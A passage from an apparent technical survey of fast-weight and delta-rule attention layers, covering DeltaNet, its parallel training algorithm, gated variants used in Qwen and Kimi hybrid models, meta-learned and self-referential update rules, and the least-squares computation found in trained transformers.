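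Repeating the writes would gradually remove the error at k_1. If the layer wrote the first pair again and then the second, the matrix would become (0.8704, −0.6528). Each further round multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of the dot product between the keys, so the matrix approaches the exact solution, (1, −0.75). But most sequences contain each pair only once, and the layer keeps no copies to replay. The mesa-layer avoids this problem by including all earlier pairs in its objective.

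Even so, one pass of the delta rule does better here than the additive rule. The two squared errors sum to 0.13, compared with 0.36 for the additive rule.

### The experiments of 2021

Schlag and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, and only some of their experiments tested the delta rule. The capacity and translation tests compared feature maps, not update rules. In translation, their longer feature map scored 26.9 BLEU with 256 outputs and 27.1 with 512. Both scores fell between those of the linear and softmax transformers.

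A second retrieval task did compare the rules. The model received 40 key-value pairs, drawn at random from 20 keys and 20 values, and then had to return the value most recently paired with one of the keys. Each key came up twice on average, so the model often had to replace an old value. The additive rule failed even though the matrix had room for all 20 keys. The delta rule beat both the additive rule and two versions of an earlier rule from the same group. According to Schlag and colleagues, the result held whether or not the number of keys exceeded the matrix's capacity.

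They then trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 30 words. The smaller models had 16-dimensional keys in each head and a context of 256 words, and the larger ones had 32-dimensional keys and a context of 384 words, so both had to store far more pairs than their keys had dimensions.

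| Test perplexity (lower is better) | 40 million parameters | 90 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear transformer, additive rule | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear transformer, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Performer, additive rule | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| Performer, delta rule | 37.2 | 31.8 |

The delta rule closed two-thirds of the linear transformer's gap to softmax attention in the smaller model and a little under half in the larger one. It slowed training from 66,000 to 63,000 words per second.

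The difference was much greater when the models ran without a limit on context. Schlag and colleagues trained the larger models while carrying the fast weights over from one stretch of text to the next, instead of resetting them. The additive model broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta model reached 29.4, slightly better than its best result with a limited context. They also compared the delta model with Transformer-XL, a softmax transformer that stores activations from earlier text. Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 65.5 when its store was the same size as DeltaNet's matrices, 30.1 with eight times as much storage, and 25.5 with 48 times as much. DeltaNet therefore used a small memory well, though softmax attention outperformed it when given the largest store.

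### Making the rule parallel

DeltaNet got little attention over the next three years because it was inefficient to train, as Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) note in *Gated Delta Networks*. With the additive rule, each write v_t k_t^T depends only on its own token, so the software can compute all the writes at once. The delta rule makes the write at step t depend on Φ_{t-1}, which contains all the earlier writes, so the 2021 code processed the text one token at a time. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large matrices, and updating a memory for a single token involves little of that.

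Yang and colleagues found a way to do most of the computation in parallel and still get the same result. They began with the observation that the matrix is still a sum of outer products, as in linear attention, but with different values:

Φ_t = Σ_{i≤t} u_i k_i^T,  with u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_{i<t} (k_i·k_t) u_i)

Each u_i is the scaled error that the layer writes at step i. In the worked example, u_1 = 1 and u_2 = −0.6. The formula uses only the values, the earlier u_i and the dot products between keys, so we can compute each u_i without building the matrix Φ at every step. Once the u_i are known, the rest is ordinary linear attention.

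But each u_t still depends on the ones before it, and the work of computing them all grows with the square of the sequence length. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the sequence into chunks. Implementations of linear attention usually use chunks of 64 or 128 tokens. To process a chunk as a whole, we need to know what happens to the matrix that comes into it. The delta rule can be rearranged as

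Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

If k_t has length 1 and β_t = 1, multiplying by the bracketed matrix erases whatever Φ_{t-1} holds in the direction of k_t and leaves all orthogonal directions alone. Over a chunk, the incoming matrix is multiplied by one such factor for every token. Multiplying out the first two factors gives

(I − β_1 k_1 k_1^T)(I − β_2 k_2 k_2^T) = I − w_1 k_1^T − w_2 k_2^T

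with w_1 = β_1 k_1 and w_2 = β_2 (k_2 − (k_1·k_2) w_1). The pattern continues for any number of factors:

w_t = β_t (k_t − Σ_{i<t} (k_i·k_t) w_i)

The whole product is therefore the identity matrix minus a sum of outer products, one per token. Numerical analysts call this the WY representation, which Christian Bischof and Charles Van Loan described in the 1980s. It lets the software store one vector w_i per token instead of a full matrix. The formula for w_t is the formula for u_t with the key in place of the value, so the software can compute both sets of vectors by solving the same small system of equations.

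If the u_i are computed as though the chunk had started with an empty matrix, the matrix at the end of the chunk is

Φ_end = Φ_start + Σ_i (u_i − Φ_start w_i) k_i^T

The term Φ_start w_i corrects for what was already in memory. Almost all of the computation is matrix multiplication, and only the updates from one chunk to the next have to run in order. A text of 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64 requires 64 sequential steps instead of 4,096.

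The faster algorithm let Yang and colleagues train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity on WikiText was 16.87, almost the same as a transformer's 16.85 and slightly better than the 17.06 of Mamba, a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory. But it was worse than the transformer at finding specific facts in a document. On a test of extracting information from web pages, it scored 49.5 per cent to the transformer's 66.6, and on a similar test with PDF documents it scored 17.2 to the transformer's 27.4. When Yang and colleagues replaced two of the DeltaNet layers with softmax attention, its scores rose to 71.0 and 29.8, both higher than the transformer's.

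They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It averaged 59.8 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 per cent for a transformer trained the same way.

Scaling the keys differently also helped. Schlag and colleagues had divided each mapped key by the sum of its components, because their models diverged otherwise. This can make the keys very short. If 64 components all equal 1/64, the key's squared length is also 1/64, so a write with β = 1 corrects only 1/64 of the error. Yang and colleagues instead scaled the keys to length 1. In a model with 340 million parameters that otherwise kept the 2021 feature map, this lowered perplexity from 31.12 to 28.03. The 2021 results may therefore understate what the delta rule can do.

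Scaling keys to length 1 also lets recent versions use values of β_t up to 2. Each write multiplies the old content in the direction of the key by 1 − β_t, which stays between −1 and 1, so the old content can't grow without limit. When β_t is above 1, the write reverses the sign of that content. This helps a model track a state that flips back and forth, such as whether a switch has been pressed an odd or even number of times.

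### Adding a forget gate

The delta rule changes the matrix in only one direction at a time. This protects old content that is still useful, but it also makes it slow to clear out content that isn't. If the text moves on to a new subject, emptying a matrix with keys of 64 components can take 64 writes, each with a different key. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh added a forget gate, which shrinks the whole matrix in a single step. Their model, Gated DeltaNet, uses the rule

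Φ_t = γ_t Φ_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

A gate γ_t close to 0 erases almost everything in the matrix, and when γ_t is close to 1, the update is nearly the ordinary delta rule. In gradient descent terms, the gate is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

The gate does not prevent interference between overlapping keys. If γ = 0.5 for the second write in the worked example, the matrix becomes (0.32, −0.24). It still returns 0 at k_2, but now only 0.32 at k_1. Forgetting helps only if the model can detect from the current token that the old content no longer matters.

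Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh tested this with "needle in a haystack" tasks, in which a model has to find one fact in a long text. They compared 1.3-billion-parameter versions of DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, which combines a forget gate with the additive rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three of the text lengths they tried.

| Task and text length | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
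|---|---|---|---|
| Find a pass-key in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Find a number in real essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Find a long identifier in real essays, 2,000 tokens | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |

The filler contains almost nothing worth storing, so forgetting can only do harm, and plain DeltaNet did best. Real essays fill the memory with other material, and the gate helped a lot there. But with essays of 8,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, Gated DeltaNet still found the number only 29.6 per cent of the time.

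The gains were smaller on ordinary text. Perplexity on WikiText was 17.71 for DeltaNet, 16.56 for Mamba2 and 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2 has a gate but no delta rule, so most of Gated DeltaNet's improvement over DeltaNet seems to come from the gate. The transformer's perplexity here was 18.53, worse than DeltaNet's, although the two had tied in the earlier experiments on different training data. The ranking of the recurrent models is probably more reliable than their lead over the transformer.

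On six tests of retrieval from real documents, DeltaNet averaged 26.2 per cent, Mamba2 29.8, Gated DeltaNet 30.6 and the transformer 37.0. A hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention over the last 2,000 tokens averaged 39.0. But the documents were also cut to 2,000 tokens, so the hybrid's softmax layers could cover all or nearly all of each one. The tests therefore do not measure how well the recurrent layers preserve facts from further back.

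### Use in large released models

Developers of large models have adopted the hybrid design, usually with three delta-rule layers per softmax attention layer. The delta-rule layers keep memory use low, and the softmax layers can still compare the current token directly with earlier ones.

| Model | Release | Delta-rule layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Gated DeltaNet, three in four | softmax |
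| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 20 with Kimi Delta Attention | 7 softmax |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 with Kimi Delta Attention | 24 softmax |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, three in four | sparse |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 with Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. According to Alibaba Cloud, its base version beat the older Qwen3-32B on most benchmarks. The instruction-tuned version also beat a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RULER, a set of long-context tests, at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't isolate Gated DeltaNet's contribution. heise online's *Alibaba's LLM Qwen3 at the next level* reports a more relevant comparison, in which the developers got better results from mixing kinds of attention than from using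 one kind in every layer.

Alibaba has kept the design. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes the combination of Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention as standard from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the ratio in Qwen3.5 as three to one. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture, has the same ratio, according to SemiAnalysis, but its remaining layers use sparse attention, which selects the parts of the context that seem important and attends only to those.

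The Chinese company Moonshot AI changed the forget gate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the single number γ_t with a separate one for each component of the key:

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} Diag(γ_t) (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

Diag(γ_t) is a matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The layer can now let some columns of Φ fade quickly and keep others much longer. The model has 48 billion parameters and also activates about 3 billion per token. Its softmax layers use multi-head latent attention, which stores the keys and values in compressed form.

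Moonshot's comparison is better controlled than Alibaba's, because the competing models had the same training recipe. The summary chart in the *Kimi Linear* report shows that, with 1.4 trillion training tokens, Kimi Linear scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. A hybrid with ordinary Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9, and a model with only softmax attention scored 47.2, so most of the gain on this benchmark came with the finer gate. Zhang and colleagues also report up to 75 per cent less memory for keys and values, as expected if only about a quarter of the layers store them. Generation was up to six times faster with a context of a million tokens.

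Kimi K3 uses the same design with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 uses training computation about 2.5 times more efficiently than its predecessor, but this figure also includes the effects of other architectural changes, new data and new training methods. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept all 69 delta-rule layers and changed only the other 24. Each of those 24 now attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier positions per query instead of the whole text.

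Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang, who worked on the parallel algorithm for DeltaNet, also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*, so a test by other developers is useful. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with a three-to-one ratio, describes one. The model's developers replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.02, and scores rose by about 5 points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 to 6 points in mathematics.

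## Networks that learn or rewrite their own update rule

DeltaNet and its gated versions use hand-designed update rules. But each rule is itself a small learning algorithm, and training might find a better one. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, approaches this problem with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a network learns one task from a short sequence of examples. In the outer loop, gradient descent or an evolutionary search adjusts whatever controls the inner loop, so that the network learns the next task better. Systems differ mainly in what the outer loop adjusts.

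### Learning with fixed weights

The simplest meta-learner has no update rule and learns a new problem by storing information from earlier examples in its activations, while its weights stay fixed after training. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained an LSTM to do this on regression problems. At each step, the network received a new input and the correct answer for the previous input, then predicted the answer for the new one. Conwell and Neil Cotter had already argued in 1990 that fixed-weight networks can learn.

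The network can learn from its errors only if it receives the correct answers. A language model gets them automatically, because each new token is what the model should have predicted at the previous step. Irie and Gershman therefore find it unsurprising that large language models learn in context. They think text from the internet could supply the variety of tasks that meta-learning needs.

A recurrent network has far more trained weights than activations, as Schmidhuber's 1993 paper pointed out. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, argue that meta-learning needs the opposite ratio, because the learning algorithm has far more parameters than it needs while the memory for what it learns is very small. Such a network tends to memorise solutions to its training tasks instead of finding a general method. When they trained one to learn handwritten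 digits, it overfitted heavily and did poorly on pictures of clothing.

### Learning the parameters of a rule

Around 1990, Samy and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote the change to a weight as a formula with adjustable parameters, then optimised those parameters over several tasks. The experimenters still decided in advance which connections could change and by how much. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, did roughly the opposite. They chose the formula themselves and let gradient descent determine how strongly it applies to each connection. Their network is recurrent, with a vector of activations h_t:

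h_t = tanh((W + A ⊙ Φ_t) h_{t-1})

Φ_{t+1} = (1 − η) Φ_t + η h_t h_{t-1}^T

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Φ_t starts at zero and holds, for each connection, a running average of the product of the activations at its two ends. W contains the ordinary weights, and A contains a plasticity coefficient for every connection. A connection with a coefficient of zero never changes during use. Gradient descent trains W, A and the single number η. The fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues is close to the special case where all coefficients are equal and fixed in advance.

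Miconi and colleagues trained a plastic network of 1,001 neurons to memorise patterns. In each episode, it saw five random patterns of 1,000 bits, three times each, and then one of the five with half its bits missing. After about 200 training episodes, it restored the pattern with less than 1 per cent of the bits wrong. They could not get an LSTM to do this. On a much easier version, with two patterns of 50 bits, an LSTM with 2,050 neurons needed about 500,000 episodes and still made errors, while a plastic network with 51 neurons needed about 2,000. They acknowledged that the task favours plastic networks, because Hopfield networks already solve it with a hand-designed rule. *Backpropamine* (2020) extended the method with neuromodulation, in which the network controls its own plasticity as it runs.

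*Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2018) uses a more flexible formula. A small network at each neuron computes signals, and each weight changes by a product of the signals from the two neurons it connects. The small networks share their parameters, so the same rule can train networks of different widths and depths.

In *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021) started from backpropagation, which needs two numbers per neuron, an activation that travels forward and an error signal that travels back. Each weight changes in proportion to the activation at its input end times the error signal at its output end. Sandler and colleagues treated the two numbers as states of the neuron and used the outer loop to learn how these states mix in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. They call the mixing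 coefficients a "genome", and every neuron uses the same one. With two states, the mixing matrices have 16 entries in all.

A genome trained on handwritten digits could also train networks to recognise letters and clothing. These networks at first learned much faster than with gradient descent, but gradient descent caught up after about 100 steps and kept improving. Genomes trained on two-layer networks diverged when applied to four layers, while one trained on four layers worked for networks with up to ten.

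The additive rule and the delta rule are both gradient steps on a loss, and Sandler and colleagues tested whether the same is true of a learned rule. If a rule follows a gradient, changing weight a must affect the update to weight b exactly as much as changing b affects the update to a, because the order of differentiation doesn't affect a second derivative. In a network with 204 weights, the learned rule failed this test. It is therefore not ordinary gradient descent on any loss, although it might be gradient descent with a different measure of distance between weights. So a learned rule can work without the kind of inner objective that the delta rule has.

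Kirsch and Schmidhuber replaced every weight in a network with a tiny LSTM. The LSTMs pass messages forward and backward through the network, and all of them share the same parameters, about 2,400 in total. Their activations, about 257,200 numbers, serve as the network's weights. A conventional recurrent network has far more parameters than activations.

They first trained the LSTMs to imitate backpropagation. The system then learned to recognise digits with 90 per cent accuracy and clothing with 80 per cent, using only forward passes, though ordinary gradient descent did better. In a second experiment, an evolutionary search found a learning rule from scratch, using only digits. This rule learned digits faster than gradient descent when both received one example at a time, and it also worked on clothing. If it got an image wrong, it nearly always got it right the next time.

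The method takes a lot of computation because it replaces each weight with an LSTM, and an LSTM with N activations needs on the order of N² operations. N was 16 in the second experiment. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also found that learning stopped improving too early, and they tried only small problems. Mathematically, their system is one large recurrent network with fixed weights, most of them shared or zero, so whether it learns in its weights or in its activations depends partly on how one describes it.

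### Recurrent fast-weight programmers

Another option is to keep the delta rule and give the slow network more information. In a DeltaNet layer, the key, value, query and write strength depend only on x_t. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, added connections from the layer's own previous output. In their Recurrent Delta Net, these connections go into the slow network:

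k_t = W_k x_t + R_k tanh(y_{t-1})

The value, query and write strength get similar extra terms. The layer can then choose where to write on the basis of what it has just read. In a second model, the Delta RNN, the connections go into the fast network:

y_t = Φ_t q_t + R_t softmax(y_{t-1})

R_t is a second matrix of fast weights, updated by its own delta rule. A third model, the Delta LSTM, turns all six weight matrices of an LSTM into fast weights.

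Irie and colleagues compared the models on WikiText-103 and on two artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a short program and must track the values of up to five variables. The other, ListOps, uses nested operations such as "the maximum of 6, 1 and the first item of another list", up to 15 levels deep.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Program, % correct | ListOps, % correct | Training speed, words per second |
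|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | – | 93.2 | 24.4 | – |
| Softmax transformer | 34.1 | 35.4 | 75.3 | 33,000 |
| Linear transformer | 38.3 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 66,000 |
| DeltaNet | 35.2 | 61.4 | 77.6 | 63,000 |
| Recurrent Delta Net | 35.2 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 35,000 |
| Delta RNN | 35.0 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 41,000 |
| Delta LSTM | 33.8 | – | – | 14,000 |

Recurrence helped most with the program task, in which each line can change a value that later lines use. The Delta RNN's score on this task was also stable, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over six runs. The scores of DeltaNet and the Recurrent Delta Net varied by nearly 20 points, so the difference between them is much less certain. On ordinary text, the extra connections made almost no difference except in the Delta LSTM, which was too slow for further experiments.

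The group also trained agents on 20 Atari games, and the Recurrent Delta Net matched or beat the linear transformer on 18. After 200 million steps, it did clearly better than an LSTM on nine games and clearly worse on six. A larger version overtook the LSTM on two of four games where the LSTM had been ahead.

The speeds in the table understate how much recurrence slows a model today. The 2021 DeltaNet code already processed tokens one at a time, so adding recurrence did not remove any parallelism across tokens. The later parallel algorithm has to compute all the keys in a chunk before it computes the writes. In the Recurrent Delta Net, each key depends on the previous output, which depends on the previous write, so the keys are not available in advance. The tanh also prevents the steps from being combined by matrix multiplication. Irie and Gershman conclude that this kind of recurrence lets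 a model perform more kinds of computation but makes training inefficient.

### A matrix that modifies itself

The 2021 paper also includes a "Delta Delta Net", a DeltaNet whose slow weights become fast weights written by another slow network. Its perplexity was 35.2, the same as DeltaNet's. This design adds a level of learning, but the highest level still has fixed weights, however many levels are added.

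Schmidhuber had long been interested in systems without a fixed top level. His 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, was about learning the learning algorithm. In 1993 he proposed a recurrent network that could read and change any of its own weights. The network selected a weight by giving its binary address through special output units. For a 64-by-64 matrix, each address would take 12 bits and select only one weight.

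Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the numbered addresses with keys and outer products. One matrix does everything. It first produces the output, a key, a query and a number b_t from the input:

(y_t, k_t, q_t, b_t) = Φ_{t-1} φ(x_t),  β_t = sigmoid(b_t)

Here φ is a function such as the softmax, whose outputs are positive and add up to one. The layer then reads the matrix twice more, with the key and with the query:

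v_old = Φ_{t-1} φ(k_t),  v_t = Φ_{t-1} φ(q_t)

Finally, it applies the delta rule to the whole matrix:

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} + β_t (v_t − v_old) φ(k_t)^T

The query retrieves the new value to write, whereas in attention it retrieves the output. With 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the matrix has 193 rows, with 64 each for the output, key and query, and one for the write strength. It has the same shape as DeltaNet's slow weights combined, but it changes at every step, and gradient descent trains only its initial state, Φ_0.

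Suppose there are two inputs, φ(x_t) and φ(k_t) are both (1, 0), φ(q_t) is (0, 1), and β_t = 1. Then v_old is the first column of the matrix and v_t is the second, so the write replaces the first column with a copy of the second. If the same input arrives again, the layer produces the output, key, query and write strength that it would previously have produced for the other input, so both its output and its next update are different.

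Since both values come from the matrix, a write can only recombine columns the matrix already has. The input affects which columns the layer combines, whereas in DeltaNet the new value comes directly from the token. In practice, Irie and colleagues used four write strengths, one for each group of rows, so the layer can, for example, quickly change how it computes its output while slowly changing how it computes its keys.

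The first test was few-shot image classification. A model received one or five labelled images from each of five classes, then had to classify a new image, so guessing would score 20 per cent. With one image per class, the self-referential matrix scored 97.4 per cent on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and DeltaNet scored 97.2. On Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, both scored 47.0 with one image per class, and DeltaNet was slightly ahead with five, 62.7 to 61.4. HyperTransformer, a method designed for few-shot learning, did better than both on Mini-ImageNet, scoring 53.8 and 67.1 respectively. Self-modification gave no clear advantage when the task stayed the same.

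The next experiment changed the task without warning, from characters to photographs. The model predicted a label for each image and received the correct label one step later. The self-referential matrix and DeltaNet scored almost the same on the characters, but on the photographs the self-referential matrix averaged 53.3 per cent accuracy and DeltaNet 50.4. This result fits the idea that a network able to change how it learns should adapt better to a new task, though the difference is small and comes from a single pair of datasets.

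In the third test, one agent had to learn six video games from ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically. The scores are averages on a scale that makes the games comparable.

| Model | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Same layer without self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

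Both models with fast weights beat the others on new levels. The self-referential matrix scored 1.4 points higher than DeltaNet, but each score had a standard deviation of almost 2 points, so this is weak evidence that self-reference itself helps. The same layer clearly did better with self-modification than without it. When the researchers erased the changes to the matrix every 50 steps, instead of at the end of a game, the score fell to 16.1, so the agent evidently needed changes that built up over more than 50 steps.

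The self-referential model processed 1,700 game steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the LSTM. Its write strengths could vary more widely but stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. Irie and colleagues also warn that a network's changes to itself are not guaranteed to preserve its training objective. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later replaced attention in a transformer with the self-referential weight matrix to learn an algorithm for continual learning.

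### How much of the rule is learned

Linear attention has a fixed update rule. DeltaNet learns to compute one number in its update rule, β_t, and the gated versions add one or more forget gates.

| System | Chosen by the designers | Learned in training | Changes during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight recurrent network | the architecture | all weights | activations |
| Linear attention | the additive rule | projections for keys, values and queries | fast weights |
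| DeltaNet | the delta rule | the same projections and one for β_t | fast weights |
| Differentiable plasticity | the product of activations | ordinary weights, plasticity of each connection, one rate | fast weights |
| Bidirectional rules | the general form of the rule | the genome | the network's weights |
| Tiny LSTMs | how the LSTMs connect | one shared set of parameters | LSTM activations |
| Self-referential matrix | the delta rule | the initial matrix | the whole matrix |

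The self-referential matrix rewrites the weights that produce the delta rule's keys, values and write strengths, but it doesn't change the rule itself. In DeltaNet, those weights stay fixed after training. The systems with tiny LSTMs or genomes learn much more of the update rule, but researchers have tested them only on much smaller problems.

Since 2022, the need for fast parallel training has favoured update rules chosen by hand. All the large models released in 2025 and 2026 with delta-rule layers use such rules. According to Irie and Gershman, the main challenge now is to let models perform more kinds of computation without making training less efficient. They describe DeltaProduct, from 2025, which applies the delta rule more than once per token. In other recent models, including Titans and the mesa-layer's successor, MesaNet, the designers specify an inner objective instead of a one-step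 rule, and an explicit optimiser searches for the fast weights that minimise it.

### Comparison with biological synapses

Much of this work is inspired by synaptic plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons as a result of their activity. In Hebb's rule, the best-known account of plasticity, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The additive rule is similar, but the value v_t need not be the activity of the receiving neuron. Differentiable plasticity is closer to Hebb's rule because it multiplies the actual activations of the two connected neurons.

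Irie and Gershman suggest how a brain might implement the additive rule for the case where keys and queries are the same. The fast weights would correspond to AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast signals between neurons and can change in strength within seconds. The value would correspond to the calcium level in the receiving neuron, which depends mainly on NMDA receptors. These usually change more slowly, so they would act as slow weights. The proposal fits the fact that changes to AMPA receptors depend on calcium. For the delta rule, they suggest that recent activity sets a calcium threshold, above which a connection strengthens and below which it weakens. A forget gate would correspond to the natural decay of synaptic changes.

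Irie and Gershman call the proposal "necessarily speculative", and it simplifies a good deal. For instance, it treats the calcium level as a linear function of the incoming signals, although the relationship is nonlinear in real neurons. The additive form can also describe plasticity that does not follow Hebb's rule. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, some connections from area CA3 to area CA1 change regardless of whether the CA1 neurons fire. Irie and Gershman treat the CA3 activity as both key and query, the CA1 activity as the output, and signals from a third area as the value.

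They also propose a different way to compare artificial and biological learning. Biologists have long objected that backpropagation is implausible in a brain, partly because it uses the same weights to send signals forward and errors back. If fast weights correspond to what an animal learns in its lifetime, training the slow weights corresponds to evolution, which shaped the animal's ability to learn. The brain would then need only the local update rule, so the objection to backpropagation would no longer apply to learning within a lifetime.

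## The least-squares computation found in trained transformers

All the fast weights described so far were designed into the network. An ordinary transformer has no fast-weight matrix, but training might still lead its layers to perform the same computation. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues looked for this by training small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences and examining the trained layers. They concluded that the layers approximately solve a least-squares problem over the sequence so far. They call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues for an optimizer that a model acquires through training.

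The idea came from a simpler experiment in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which trained transformers on explicit regression tasks. The model receives examples (x_i, y_i) and must predict y for a new x. A single linear attention layer learned to take one step of gradient descent on the examples, and deeper networks did better than the same number of plain steps because they also transformed the inputs. Because these models were trained only on regression, the later experiments used ordinary next-item prediction.

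### Sequences that a model cannot memorise

The sequences come from dynamical systems, in which each state determines the next, apart from some noise. In the simplest task the model observes the whole state, a vector s_t of ten numbers, and

s_{t+1} = M s_t + noise

M is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. In a harder, partially observed task, the state has 15 components and the model receives only five numbers computed from them. In the nonlinear task, a small neural network transforms the state before M multiplies it. Most sequences are 50 steps long.

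Every sequence has its own M. A model therefore can't do well by storing one M in its slow weights, and has to work out the matrix from the observations. The natural way to do this is to choose the Φ that minimises

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_{i<t} ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖²

This is the inner objective from the background section, with each observation as a key and the next observation as its value. If the noise is Gaussian, the M that minimizes this objective is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. Any model that predicts these sequences well must therefore perform roughly as well as least squares, so we cannot tell from good predictions alone how the model makes them.

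### One layer as one gradient step

von Oswald and colleagues first proved that a linear attention layer can take a gradient step on this objective if its weights have the right values. Their Proposition 1 assumes that each token has three blocks:

x_t = (Φ_0 s_t, s_t, s_{t-1})

The first block is an initial prediction of the next observation, made with some starting matrix Φ_0. The other two are the current and previous observations. The layer adds the following to each token:

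Δx_t = Σ_{i≤t} P W_v x_i (W_k x_i · W_q x_t)

P is one more learned matrix, which puts the output back into the format of a token. Only two products of the weight matrices affect the result, and Proposition 1 sets them to

```
           [ 0   ηI   −ηΦ_0 ]                 [ 0   0   0 ]
P W_v  =   [ 0   0     0    ]     W_k^T W_q = [ 0   0   0 ]
           [ 0   0     0    ]                 [ 0   I   0 ]
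```

Each entry is itself a matrix, which acts on one block of the token. The right-hand product has a single identity matrix, in the third row and second column. It compares the third block of an earlier token, s_{i-1}, with the second block of the current one, s_t. The key is therefore s_{i-1} and the query is s_t. The top row of the left-hand product turns token i into η(s_i − Φ_0 s_{i-1}), the error that the starting matrix makes on that pair, multiplied by the step size. The rows of zeros leave the two observations in the token unchanged. Adding everything up, the first block changes by

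η Σ_{i≤t} (s_i − Φ_0 s_{i-1}) (s_{i-1} · s_t)

This is exactly one gradient step on L_t, applied to s_t. The first block, which held the prediction of Φ_0, now holds that of the improved matrix, though the layer never computes that matrix explicitly. If Φ_0 = 0, the computation is the additive rule of linear attention, with each observation stored as a value whose key is the previous observation.

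For example, let M turn a vector by 90 degrees, with no noise. The sequence starts (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and then repeats. At the third step, the layer has stored the key (1, 0) with the value (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) with the value (−1, 0). The current observation (−1, 0) has a dot product of −1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so with Φ_0 = 0 and η = 1 the layer predicts −(0, 1) = (0, −1), which is correct. At the fifth step, the observation is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the first key, −1 with the third and 0 with the other two, so the layer predicts (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2) instead of (0, 1).

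The right step size depends on the position in the sequence, but the layer uses one η at every position. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights, one gradient step is the best a linear layer can do here. The best step size approaches 3/(2T) for sequences of maximum length T, which is a compromise between positions. If the right factor at step t were 1/t, choosing η to minimise the sum of (1 − ηt)² over all T steps would give the same value for large T.

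### Further layers approximate the inverse

Because attention is causal, k layers of this kind do not take k steps of proper gradient descent. Each earlier position has computed its update from only the observations before it, so the errors that a second layer adds up come from many different matrices. Von Oswald and colleagues expected this to be slower than proper gradient descent. They use the extra layers differently in their Proposition 2.

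Let S be the matrix whose columns are s_1 to s_{t-1}. Applied to s_t, the regularised least-squares solution from the background section gives

Φ s_t = (Σ_{i<t} s_{i+1} s_i^T) (S S^T + (1/λ) I)^{-1} s_t

The sum in the first bracket is what one layer already computes. If the layer received the vector

q = (S S^T + (1/λ) I)^{-1} s_t

as its query instead of s_t, a single step with η = 1 and Φ_0 = 0 would give the exact answer. Transforming a problem so that gradient descent solves it faster is called preconditioning, and q is the preconditioned input. The earlier layers only have to compute q.

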